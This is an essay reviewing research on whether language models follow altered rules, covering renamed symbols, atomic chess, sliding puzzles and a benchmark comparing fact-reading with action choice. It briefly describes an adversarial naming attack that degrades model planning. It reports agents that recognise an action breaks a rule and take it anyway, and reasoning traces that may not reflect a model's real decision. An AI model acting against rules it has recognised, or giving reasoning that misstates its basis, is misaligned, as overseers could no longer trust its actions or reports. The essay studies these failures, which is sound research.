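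The study measures how well models apply rules and track state, not how well they plan or pursue goals, even when they choose their own moves. Choosing moves can make the task easier. On the Rubik's Cube, GPT-OSS got 10% of the final positions right after five given moves, but 90% after five moves of its own. It may have picked turns whose effects were easy to follow.

### Renaming every symbol

To find out how much the models relied on familiar names, Świechowski and colleagues replaced every name in the game descriptions except the language's own keywords. They used numbered placeholders such as "term12", unrelated dictionary words or random strings. "Cell", for example, became "openvessel" in the dictionary version and "AoinIj6" in the random one. The structure of the rules stayed the same. These are the strict scores after five given moves:

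| Names | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Dictionary words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

Replacing the original names with dictionary words lowered performance the most. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the words' ordinary meanings interfere with the rules, whereas random strings have no meaning that could interfere. The difference between dictionary words and random strings was statistically significant for the three stronger models, but only Flash's result would remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from original names to random strings was not significant.

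When random strings replaced the names in the description, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got none of the final positions right in the two small versions of checkers. The assumption that squares persist therefore doesn't depend on recognizing the word "checkers" or any other name.

Misleading symbols also hurt performance more than unfamiliar ones in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which asked models to run short programs under rules given in the prompt. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that a plus sign meant subtraction, and another replaced the operators with symbols from a rare script. As a comprehension check, the models matched formal rules to plain descriptions, and most did so almost perfectly in every version. Yet with one way of writing the rules, QwQ 32B's accuracy on the programs fell from 98% to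 7% with swapped operators, but only to 86% with the rare symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 98% or above throughout, so this interference does not affect every model.

Renaming can also lower scores on tasks that set a goal. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) progressively renamed the terms in a block-stacking puzzle without changing its solutions. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible in the current position. A lower planning score can therefore reflect trouble applying the rules.

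In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small model to invent names that would make other models' plans fail. On a task that involved reaching an object in a grid, DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 97% with the original names to 29% with the invented ones. When asked what the invented names meant, DeepSeek-R1 recovered most of the meanings, and it planned well once the researchers rewrote the task with its translations. It could apparently interpret the names and plan separately but had trouble doing both at once.

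Newer models do much better on renamed tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning tasks from eight families, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place. With random strings, DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 tasks instead of 157, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 instead of 245. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the families from their structure, so memory may have helped it on those. On the other four, which it never recognized, it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the ordinary names.

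Some of the valid plans ran to more than 200 steps. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, would complete that many without an error less than once in 25,000 attempts. The strongest models must therefore be far more reliable than that at each step, or able to correct their mistakes before they answer.

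## Atomic chess: refuting a move and then playing it

The planning tasks with renamed symbols had a goal but no opponent. Atomic chess has both, and it changes the rule for captures. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on it. Both models played worse under the atomic rule than under the ordinary one. In some reasoning traces, the model worked out that a move was bad under the atomic rule and then played it.

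### The rules and one position

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion. According to *Atomic*, the rules page on the chess site Lichess, the explosion removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and every piece other than a pawn on the eight surrounding squares. A player who blows up the enemy king wins at once, even while in check. Players may not blow up their own king, so a king can never capture. The other rules of chess stay the same, including checkmate.

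The rules of atomic chess differ between versions. In GNU's *Atomic Chess*, a player has to destroy the opponent's king to win and may legally leave their own king exposed. A fair test therefore has to include the rules as well as the game's name.

In the position below, capitals are White's pieces, small letters are Black's (*n* is a knight), and it is White's turn.

```
8  .  .  .  r  .  .  k  .
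7  .  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  .  Q  .  .  .  .
4  .  .  .  .  .  .  n  .
3  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1  .  .  .  .  .  .  K  .
   a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

In ordinary chess, White should take the rook on d8 with the queen. That is checkmate, because Black's own pawns hem in the king and no black piece can block the queen or capture it.

Under the atomic rule, the same capture removes the queen and the rook. Black's king survives because it is three squares away. Black's knight then takes the pawn on f2 or h2, and the explosion destroys White's king.

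White can win by taking the pawn on f7 with the queen. Black's king is on g8, next to f7, so it explodes. In ordinary chess this move loses the queen, because the king takes it.

| White's move | Ordinary chess | Atomic chess |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes rook on d8 | White wins | White loses next move |
| Queen takes pawn on f7 | White loses the queen | White wins |

A one-step check for this position might ask which piece is on d8 after the queen captures there. The answer is the white queen in ordinary chess and no piece in atomic chess. A model that answers correctly has identified that the capture removes the queen, but it must also find the knight's reply to work out that the capture loses the game.

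### Measuring a mistake under two rules

Co and Konuganti measured how much each move reduced the player's chances of winning. They started with a chess engine, a program that searches possible continuations and scores a position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). With enough search, these scores can serve as the correct answer, according to *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026).

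Centipawns are a poor measure of how much a mistake matters, because losing three pawns' worth of advantage is a disaster in a level game and nearly harmless in one that is already won. Lichess therefore converts them into a percentage chance of winning, using a formula that simplifies to:

Win% = 100 / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

| Score before the move | Score after | Win% before | Win% after | Loss |
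|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −300 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| +900 | +600 | 96% | 90% | 6 points |

Co and Konuganti compared the two games by having the models play each position under both rules, using a matching engine for each. In the example position, taking the rook loses nothing under the ordinary rule and about 100 points under the atomic one.

The comparison works only if a given Win% means the same thing in both games. Lichess fitted its formula to games between strong players of ordinary chess. A three-pawn advantage could mean a higher or lower chance of winning in atomic chess, where a single capture can end the game. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti describe their Win% scale as calibrated, which is what the comparison requires.

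### Choosing positions where the rules disagree

The test used 200 conflict positions from Lichess, 100 from ordinary games and 100 from atomic games. In each, the best move in ordinary chess was a severe blunder in atomic chess. Co and Konuganti call the degree of conflict *variant divergence*, and researchers can make the test harder or easier by raising or lowering the divergence required.

Any unfamiliar position appears under both rules, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain a gap between them. Drawing positions from both atomic and ordinary games also helps, because each kind of game produces positions that the other rarely reaches.

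The effect was hidden when Co and Konuganti compared the two rules without selecting positions where they conflict. In a made-up example, a model loses 10 points per move under either rule in most positions, but where the rules conflict it loses 40 under the atomic rule and 10 under the ordinary one. If the rules conflict in one position in twenty, the model's average loss is 11.5 points under the atomic rule and 10 under the ordinary one, a difference few researchers would notice.

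The results on the selected positions are therefore close to the worst case and do not show how much worse the models play atomic chess in general.

Selecting positions this way also introduces a bias. A move can lower a player's chance of winning by 40 points only if that chance was at least 40% to begin with. In every chosen position, the player therefore has a lot to lose under the atomic rule, but may have less to lose under the ordinary one. Even a player with no habits might lose more under the atomic rule in these positions.

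The example position is extreme, because 30 of White's 31 legal moves let Black win immediately under the atomic rule. A player choosing at random would nearly always lose, even with no preference for the best move in ordinary chess. It would help to measure a random player's losses under each rule, and how often a model's atomic blunder was exactly the move that ordinary chess recommends. A high rate of such blunders would be much more direct evidence of habit than the average loss is.

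### What the models lost

On these positions, the two models lost on average 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the atomic rule as under the ordinary one. Co and Konuganti report this result in four workshop papers with the same models and the same range, so the papers count here as one experiment.

A larger ratio does not always mean worse atomic play. The ratio is the loss in atomic chess divided by the loss in ordinary chess, so it also rises if a model gets better at ordinary chess and no better at atomic chess. Nor does it show the size of the losses, since a ratio of four could mean losing 40 points instead of 10, or 4 instead of 1. Both models are also well behind the best ones now, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

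Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* also reports that more reasoning reduced the loss under the atomic rule but did not eliminate it. This suggests that part of the problem was working out consequences, since understanding a short rule should take little reasoning, while tracing an explosion and the reply to it takes more. The result is weaker evidence about the remaining loss, which could come from a persistent habit or a lack of practice. The models were probably trained on far more text about ordinary chess than about atomic chess, and even a careful player does worse in a game they know less well.

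Co and Konuganti interpret the gap as *policy-level memorization*, meaning that the model has memorized a way of choosing moves rather than particular passages of text that a researcher could get it to repeat. The conflict positions are well suited to finding such memorization because a memorized way of playing does the most damage there. But the average loss alone can't distinguish such memorization from weak atomic play.

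### Removing the rule from the prompt

Co and Konuganti also ran the test without stating the atomic rule, and the models' performance collapsed. Removing the rule would have made no difference if the models had been ignoring it, so it must have changed many of their moves.

This control partly serves as a comprehension check. It scores only the model's moves, so unlike the restatement check in the 2023 chess test with swapped pieces, it measures whether the model uses the rule.

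The control provides less evidence about how well the models understood the rule. A model that understood only that captures are dangerous would avoid some blunders and score better than a model that wasn't given the rule. In the example position, it would avoid taking the rook but also miss the winning capture on f7.

An average also can't show what happened in any single position. Suppose a model loses 60 points per move without the rule and 20 with it. It may have applied the rule everywhere with moderate skill, or it may have played perfectly in two-thirds of the positions and completely failed to apply the rule in the rest. Misunderstanding would account for none of the remaining loss in the first case, while in the second the model would have fallen back on habit despite being given the rule. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about the positions where the model went wrong,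 which the reasoning traces can provide.

### Unpropagated refutation

Co and Konuganti found a recurring pattern in the traces that they call *unpropagated refutation*. The model correctly works out what a move would do under the atomic rule, concludes that the move is bad, and then selects it. In the example position, the model would take the rook after writing that doing so removes White's queen and lets the knight blow up White's king.

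In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti distinguish playing a move after refuting it from not knowing the rule. The models had the rule word for word in the system prompt (the standing instructions given before the task), and they submitted the refuted move through a tool call, a structured command that carries out an action. Co and Konuganti regard the pattern as a safety problem for AI agents, which may also recognize that an action breaks a rule and take it anyway.

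Their distinction is sound for the positions where the pattern appears. A correct refutation shows that the model read the rule and applied it to the move. If the refutation includes the opponent's reply, the model also looked ahead. That is more than most comprehension checks require, and it concerns the same move that the model went on to play. The model failed at the last step, when it should have used its analysis to choose a move.

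Some cases that look like this may have simpler explanations. The model may refute every move it considers and still have to play one. This could easily happen in the example position if the model overlooks the capture on f7, because every other move loses. The model may also withdraw its refutation later in the trace after finding an apparent flaw in it, or write down the wrong move by accident. In a clear case, the model never withdraws the refutation and has considered a better move without rejecting it.

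It also matters how often a model avoids a move it has refuted. Suppose it refutes the best move from ordinary chess in 80 positions. If it still plays that move in 5 of them, its analysis nearly always controls its choice. If it does so in 40, the analysis has much less influence. Someone reading through the failures would see a recurring pattern in either case.

Co and Konuganti call unpropagated refutation, in which a model refutes a move and then plays it, the dominant failure in combining the atomic rule with the choice of a move. They are comparing it only with other failures of that kind, so it may not account for most of the lost points. Counting how often the models play refuted moves in ordinary chess would also be useful, because if they do so just as often, the rule change isn't the cause.

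### Can a trace replace a comprehension check?

A reasoning trace can be used as evidence of what a model can work out or of why it chose its move. The first use requires much less trust in the trace.

A refutation is part of the model's output, like an answer to a test question, so a researcher can check it with an engine. If it is correct, it counts as evidence that the model can apply the rule, even if it didn't influence the move. The main risk is that the refutation may be correct by luck or habit. For example, a model that writes "this capture loses my queen" about every capture will often be right in atomic chess.

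Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found this kind of stock explanation in a model trained to play ordinary chess and explain its moves. After the first stage of training, the model falsely announced checkmate in 28 of 100 test positions. Its justifications for these claims were nearly the same on unrelated boards, with a text similarity of 0.68, compared with 0.27 for its explanations of real, distinct moves. Further training eliminated the false checkmates, but the model chose the engine's best move no more often than before. A refutation is therefore more convincing if it names the squares and pieces involved, and if the model doesn't make the same objection to safe captures.

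A reasoning trace can show that a model understood a rule in a particular position, but a missing refutation doesn't show that it misunderstood. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites earlier work in which models silently corrected errors in their reasoning, so that the final answer was better than the text before it. A model may likewise see that a capture loses without writing it down. A comprehension check is better in this respect because the model has to answer the same question in every position.

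Explaining why a model chose a move requires a *faithful* trace, one that reflects the information the model relied on. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the relevant information in the prompt reaches the answer through the trace, and as unfaithful when that information affects the answer directly. For example, a misleading hint in the prompt may change a model's answer while the trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

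Such a shortcut could produce unpropagated refutation. The model might pick the best move in ordinary chess directly from the board, while writing out an analysis that has no effect on its choice. Results on other tasks make this plausible. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine openly available models on seven reasoning benchmarks and compared when a model internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in its trace. The two times often differed, and in the most common mismatch the model kept writing after it had settled. A refutation written after that point would come too late to change the move. However, the models were fairly small, and the benchmarks did not include atomic chess.

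*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, notes findings that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do well. Atomic chess seems to require such reasoning, since both models did better with more of it. So their traces probably influenced many of their moves, even if the refutations in some positions did not.

Researchers can test this influence by changing the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut traces short, inserted mistakes and reworded the explanations. How much the answer depended on the trace varied substantially between tasks, so a result from mathematics may not hold for chess. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that a faithful trace can also be wrong, so researchers have to check separately whether the reasoning is correct.

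For atomic chess, the test could start from traces that contain a correct refutation of a move. The researcher would stop the model just after the refutation and have it continue many times, then repeat this with the refutation deleted. If the model played the refuted move equally often in both versions, the refutation had no measurable influence on its choice. If the model played the move much more often without the refutation, the refutation was reducing its habit of playing that move, though not always enough to prevent it.

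## A sliding puzzle with the legal moves supplied

Researchers can give a model a complete list of legal moves instead of asking whether it knows the rules. The model then doesn't need to work out which moves are allowed. Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tried this with the 8-puzzle in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, without changing the puzzle's rules. No model solved any puzzles with the list, and the researchers concluded that the models were poor at planning. But the list came with other changes to the task, and loss of memory may explain much of the failure.

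The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and one empty space on a three-by-three grid. A move slides a neighboring tile into the space, and the goal is to put the tiles in order, with the space at the bottom right. Every solvable position is at most 31 moves from the goal. Schepanowski and Ling drew 50 positions at random, ten from each of five difficulty bands. They tested GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, none of which could run code.

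### Whole solutions in one answer

At first, each model had to write out a complete solution in one go. One prompt gave only the rules, and another added three worked solutions. A third presented the same examples as a search, with each possible move scored by how far the tiles would then be from their places. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles with the search prompt, 22% with the worked solutions and about 8% with the rules alone. GPT-5-mini solved at most about 8%, Gemini solved one puzzle and Llama solved none.

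Illegal moves were the main reason that Gemini and Llama failed, but an illegal move doesn't show that a model has misunderstood the rules. In one answer, Gemini slid tile 6 down and recorded the board as if tile 2 had moved down too. A dot marks the empty space:

```
Real board      Gemini's record
2 1 3           . 1 3
. 4 7           2 4 7
6 5 8           6 5 8
```

Gemini then slid tile 1 into the space, a state-tracking error because the move was legal on the board it had recorded but not on the real one.

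Schepanowski and Ling next gave each model up to three more attempts at the puzzles it had failed, starting from the last valid board. The retries came with no comment, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, or with that explanation plus the length of the shortest solution. With the fullest feedback and the search prompt, GPT-5-Thinking's total success rate rose to 68%. Its successful runs took 49 moves on average, when 21 would have been enough. Gemini went from one solved puzzle to nine with only the rules and no feedback, so a valid board and another try were enough to help it.

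### One legal move at a time

In the last part of the study, the models chose one move per call. Each time, Schepanowski and Ling showed the model the current board, the legal moves and its previous move. They applied its choice and asked again, for up to 50 moves.

| | Whole solution | Whole solution, with retries | One move per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees the true board | At the start | At the start of each attempt | Before every move |
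| Model sees the legal moves | No | No | Yes |
| Model can follow one plan | Yes | Within an attempt | No |
| GPT-5-Thinking, best score | 30% | 68% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini, best score | About 8% | 18% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best score | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, best score | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every trial, Gemini in 92% of them and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini usually kept going until the move limit, but after an average of almost 47 moves, the tiles were only about six steps closer to their places.

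Schepanowski and Ling argue that this condition isolates planning, because the models no longer had to track the board or work out the legal moves. But the models also could no longer carry a plan from one call to the next, as they could when writing a whole solution, because each call gave them the current board with no record of earlier boards or reasoning. GPT-5-Thinking's score fell from 30% to zero although the task had become easier in one respect, so something else must have made it harder.

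But the fall from 30% overstates the effect. The prompt for single moves resembled the rules-only prompt, and GPT-5-Thinking had solved only about four of the 50 puzzles with that one. A drop from four to none could be due to chance. Gemini's drop from nine to none is stronger evidence of an effect, because it had solved those nine with only the rules and an occasional correct board, though the comparison is inexact because Gemini had up to four attempts at each puzzle.

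### What counted as a loop

A trial ended as soon as a board repeated, so a "loop" could be a single step back. *PACE* (2026) points out that every move in a sliding puzzle is reversible, so a wrong move wastes steps but never makes the puzzle unsolvable. Under this stopping rule, however, undoing a wrong move ended the trial. The prompt included an instruction not to undo the previous move, but it didn't mention that returning to any earlier board would end the trial.

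Forgetting can't explain why a model immediately reverses a move, because the prompt included the previous move. In the one trial of this kind that Schepanowski and Ling print, Llama slid tile 1 into the space and then slid it back.

A player who never undoes the last move needs at least 12 moves to repeat a board, for example by cycling three tiles around a two-by-two block until they return to their starting positions. A model with no record of those moves may not notice that it is returning to an earlier board. Schepanowski and Ling count these longer loops together with immediate reversals, but the length of each trial would help separate them. Any trial that ended in a loop before the twelfth move must have ended in an immediate reversal.

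The prompt may also have encouraged reversals, because it asked for the move that made the most progress toward the goal. GPT-5-Thinking reached this board in one of its earlier attempts:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 5 |

Tiles 2 and 3 are each one step from their places and tile 5 is two steps away, so the total distance is four. Every legal move raises it to five, and the shortest solution takes at least 16 moves. A solver therefore has to make moves that increase the distance. On the next call, undoing such a move looks like progress, unless the model still has its reason for the move or can work it out again.

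### Would more memory have helped?

A perfect planner wouldn't need memory in this puzzle. At each turn, it could find a shortest solution from the current board and play the first move. The zero scores therefore show that none of the models could do this reliably.

The format matters a lot for a weaker planner. It has to find one working solution when it writes the whole solution at once, but if it makes one move per call, it has to find a good continuation on every call, and even a small error rate compounds over a long solution.

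Evidence from other tasks suggests that memory does prevent some loops. In *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), language models played chess against each other with the last ten moves in the prompt, because games without them often ended in draws by repetition. *RLiD* (2026) describes a small model trained on household tasks that often failed because it searched the same three or four places repeatedly. Giving the model a list of the places it had and hadn't visited raised its final success rate from 91.8% to 97.8%.

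Memory also matters for much newer models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of interactive puzzles. The two settings kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed older parts of the record. In one game, no leading model had solved any level beyond the first with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings enabled. Quesma's *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a similar problem with a test program that discarded the reasoning between calls, so the model had to work through the puzzle almost from scratch on every turn.

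The closest existing test of the memory explanation counts against it. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move per call, with the current position and all their earlier moves in view, and the program blocked illegal moves. The models still got stuck in loops, and they began to fail with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution.

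A record of moves is not always enough, because it doesn't preserve the plan behind them. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the Tower of Hanoi has a well-known solution, which a model may be able to recite in one answer. They also ran each test only once.

### A condition that would decide it

A better test would keep the one-move format of the 8-puzzle study and vary only how much of the trial's history the model receives. One version would add a list of every board already visited, and another would also include the model's earlier reasoning. Trials would continue after a repeated board. The baseline would use the same instructions but ask for the whole solution at once.

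If the added memory raised success to at least the baseline, lost memory would explain the collapse. If the loops stopped but the models moved aimlessly until they reached the move limit, as GPT-5-mini did, weak planning would be the better explanation. If a model kept returning to boards on the list, forgetting those boards could not explain the repeats.

Keeping the reasoning also gives the model more text to work with, which might help by itself. In a study of agents that manage files, *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) controls for this by replacing the model's reasoning in some runs with reasoning it had written for a different episode. Using the same control in the puzzle would show whether the model benefits from its actual plan or from any reasoning at all.

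The choice of boards also matters. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) uses 320 boards with shortest solutions of 10 to 40 moves, none of which requires moving a tile farther from its goal position. On such boards, telling a model to make the most progress would no longer steer it away from the solution.

A new test should also include current models. The 8-puzzle study included none newer than 2025. Corrêa and colleagues have since obtained valid plans of more than 200 steps on other puzzles, so the study's success rates are probably out of date.

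### Legal moves on request in chess

On each turn in *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), a model could request the board, request the list of legal moves or make a move. It had no record of earlier turns. In the main test, its opponent chose moves at random.

The models still attempted about 75 illegal moves per thousand, sometimes just after receiving the list of legal ones. For every thousand moves, they also gave about 123 replies that the program couldn't read as any of the three actions. Such errors ended 24% of games for reasoning models and 72% for the others.

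Avoiding these errors wasn't enough to win. One version of GPT-4o drew 90% of its games against the random player, mostly by reaching the move limit, much as GPT-5-mini did in the sliding puzzle. o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won every game.

Kolasani and colleagues also varied the information available to two models, with 30 games per condition. With a draw counted as half a win, Grok 3 Mini scored 63% when it could request the legal moves and 37% when it couldn't, with the same board notation in both conditions. For o4-mini, the scores were 95% and 87%, a difference that could be due to chance.

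Adding the earlier moves of the game reduced severe mistakes from 9.1% to 3.5% of moves for Grok 3 Mini and from 11.2% to 1.6% for o4-mini. The history helped even though a chess engine can choose a good move from the board alone. This makes it more likely that missing history hurt the models in the 8-puzzle.

Supplying the list can also lead models to choose worse moves. In *ChessArena*, it nearly eliminated illegal moves by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both chose one of the three best moves slightly less often. The rate fell from 62.0% to 58.7% for o3 and from 40.5% to 37.6% for Gemini. The list may have led them to do less analysis of their own.

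### The same intervention under a changed rule

The 8-puzzle study kept the usual rule, so it can't show how well models adapt to a new one. In a game with a changed rule, a list of legal moves would help most if the change affected how pieces move. A model choosing from the list couldn't make a move that only the default rule allows. This would remove a real source of error, since Świechowski and colleagues found that models often can't list the legal moves correctly from written rules. But the list covers only the current turn, so the model would still have to apply the changed rule itself when looking ahead.

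The list of legal moves is much less useful if the rule change affects what a move does or who wins. In misère tic-tac-toe, the legal moves are the empty squares, just as in the ordinary game. In the atomic chess position described earlier, capturing the rook is legal in both atomic and ordinary chess. To rule out misunderstanding in these games, a researcher would also have to supply the result of each move, such as the board after the explosion or the winner if the move ends the game.

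The list should be tested under both rules, because it may help under the default rule too. Suppose a model wins 80% of its games under the default rule and 50% under the changed one. If the list raises these scores to 85% and 80%, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, and most of the original gap came from trouble with legal moves. If the list raises both scores by ten points, the gap is still 30 points and has another cause.

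## Asking about the facts and the action in the same situation

Supplying the legal moves removes one possible source of error from a task. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) instead left the task unchanged and separately asked each model about the facts behind its next action. These questions concerned the same situation as the action, whereas the 2023 checks used a different input from the main task, such as counting up by one instead of adding.

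Most of the systems in the study are *System One models*, which pick from a list of options in a single pass and write no text. They are cheap and fast (one, called JEV, typically took a fifth of a second), but they leave no reasoning to examine when they choose wrongly. Li and colleagues tested fourteen of them, along with three ordinary language models with reasoning switched off. For comparison, they added OpenAI's GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers.

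### Four possible outcomes

The test has 19,663 situations, mostly from simulated households, grid worlds, cooking games and customer-service desks. In each one, the model is given the goal, a record of what has happened so far, any rules that apply and every action it may take. It chooses an action and answers factual questions, such as what the agent is holding or whether its last action worked. It answers each question separately, without being shown its other answers. In the simulators, an action counts as right if it is the first step of a shortest plan based on what the agent has seen, or if it explores somewhere new when the agent hasn't yet seen what it needs.

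In this made-up household example, the task is to put a clean mug on the shelf. The agent has taken a mug from the desk, carried it to the sink and washed it, so it should now walk to the shelf. The last two columns show how often each outcome occurred in the whole test.

| Facts | Action | In the example | JEV | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Answers that the mug is clean, walks to the shelf | 66.0% | 84.4% |
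| Right | Wrong | Answers that the mug is clean, walks back to the desk | 17.3% | 9.9% |
| Wrong | Right | Answers that the mug is dirty, walks to the shelf | 10.4% | 4.0% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Answers that the mug is dirty, washes it again | 6.4% | 1.7% |

"Right" in the first column means the model answered every factual question about the situation correctly. A single mistake, even on an unimportant fact, makes it "wrong", which may partly explain why JEV still chose the right action in 62% of the situations where it had missed a fact. The label also covers only the facts the researchers asked about, so in the second row the model may not know, for example, where the shelf is.

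### What the 85% figure means

When the six most accurate systems chose a wrong action, they usually had every measured fact right. This was true of 85% of wrong actions for GPT-6.1 and 73% to 81% for the five fast systems. Li and colleagues conclude that strong models mostly read correctly and then act wrongly.

The percentage alone doesn't support that conclusion. GPT-6.1 had all the facts right in 94.3% of situations, so if reading and acting were unrelated, about 94% of its wrong actions would occur in those situations. The actual figure is lower. Similarly, most road accidents may involve sober drivers because most drivers are sober, so testing whether drinking matters requires comparing the accident rates of drunk and sober drivers.

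| System | Situations with all facts right | Wrong actions with all facts right | Error rate, all facts right | Error rate, some fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 77.7% | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.8% | 78.0% | 19.1% | 30.1% |
| Clef-27B | 83.3% | 76.0% | 20.4% | 32.2% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |

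GPT-6.1 chose the right action 89.5% of the time when it had all the facts right and 70.1% of the time when it missed any. It was nearly three times as likely to act wrongly after missing a fact, so reading matters. For all six systems, the share of wrong actions made with the facts right was lower than it would be if reading and acting were unrelated.

Li and colleagues also report that this share grows as systems become more accurate. This is largely expected if the more accurate systems also read better, since they would then get the facts right more often, whether their actions are right or wrong.

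It is more useful to estimate how many errors would disappear if a model acted as well after missing a fact as it does with all the facts right. GPT-6.1's overall error rate would fall from 11.6% to 10.5%, and JEV's from 23.7% to 20.8%, so only about a tenth of the errors would go away. This supports the conclusion that misreading the measured facts explains few of these errors, and supports it better than the 85% does. The estimate is rough, because the situations where models miss facts may also be the ones where it is harder to act.

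When GPT-6.1 got the facts right but chose an action scored as wrong, the action was often just as good as the listed answers. The researchers computed the best continuation exactly in the three simulators and found that this was true of 34% of these actions in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the cooking game. In customer service, GPT-6.1 often replied to the customer when the answer key called for a database action, and this caution was scored as a mistake.

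Mistakes in the factual answer key had the opposite effect. In 303 household situations, the key gave the agent's location as a neighboring object, such as the countertop beside the coffee machine, so models that read the text correctly were marked wrong. Excluding the affected records raised the share of household errors in which the model had the facts right from 66% to 71% for JEV and from 81% to 89% for Gemma.

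The errors also cluster. Fourteen fast systems chose the right action more than half the time, but in the same 141 situations all fourteen got the facts right and chose the wrong action. If their errors had been scattered at random among similar situations, they would not all have failed in the same one. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that something about those situations makes them hard. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern, though, so I would check these 141 by hand first. GPT-6.1 got 40% of them right.

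### When right answers point to the decision

Suppose an agent is looking for a mug. It stands in the middle of a room with empty hands, and its last action succeeded. It should go to the desk if it has seen a mug there, or to the drawer if it has seen one there instead. Questions about where it is, what it holds and whether its last action worked have the same right answers in both cases, so a model can answer them all correctly without knowing where to go. If it then goes to the wrong place, it might have made a bad decision or forgotten where the mug was.

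Li and colleagues turn this into a condition that researchers can check without running a model. Keep the goal, the rules and everything else the questions don't cover the same, and group together the situations that share the same right answers. Call such a group *S*, and let *G*(*s*) be the set of right actions in situation *s*. The questions are *sufficient* for the group if

⋂ *G*(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over every *s* in *S*

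The condition requires at least one action to be right in every situation in the group. Otherwise, a wrong action after right answers can't be attributed to the decision alone. In the example, adding the question "Where was a mug last seen?" would split the group in two and meet the condition.

Comparing situations only two at a time can miss cases where no single action is right in all of them. If the right actions are *a* or *b* in one situation, *b* or *c* in a second, and *a* or *c* in a third, every pair shares a right action, but no action is right in all three. A researcher can check every group of situations in a small simulated world, but finding no counterexample in real customer-service records doesn't prove that there isn't one.

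Even when the answers to the factual questions are sufficient for choosing the best action, working out that action can be hard. A chess player could correctly say where every piece stands, whose turn it is and every other detail of the position, and still lose through poor look-ahead. If a model answers such questions correctly but acts wrongly, this suggests that the problem is in the decision, but not whether the model failed to plan, fell back on habit or didn't put the facts together.

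### Reading and deciding at the same time

To remove that ambiguity, Li and colleagues wrote 1,200 situations in which the questions are sufficient and the decision needs no look-ahead. The model gets four rules in order, with a default action in case none applies, and has to follow the first rule whose condition holds. A refund procedure of this kind might be:

1. If someone has reported the account stolen, send the case to security.
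2. If the item arrived damaged, send a replacement.
3. If the order is more than 30 days old, refuse the refund.
4. If the customer paid with a gift card, refund the card.
5. Otherwise, refund the original payment.

The record establishes eight yes-or-no facts, and later events sometimes overturn earlier ones. Four of the facts matter to the rules, and the other four are distractors that each make some other action look reasonable. For example, the customer may have mentioned a missing invoice when one of the nine available actions is to send an invoice. If the item arrived damaged and the order is 40 days old, the right action is to send a replacement. Refusing the refund would skip rule 2, and sending the invoice would ignore the procedure altogether.

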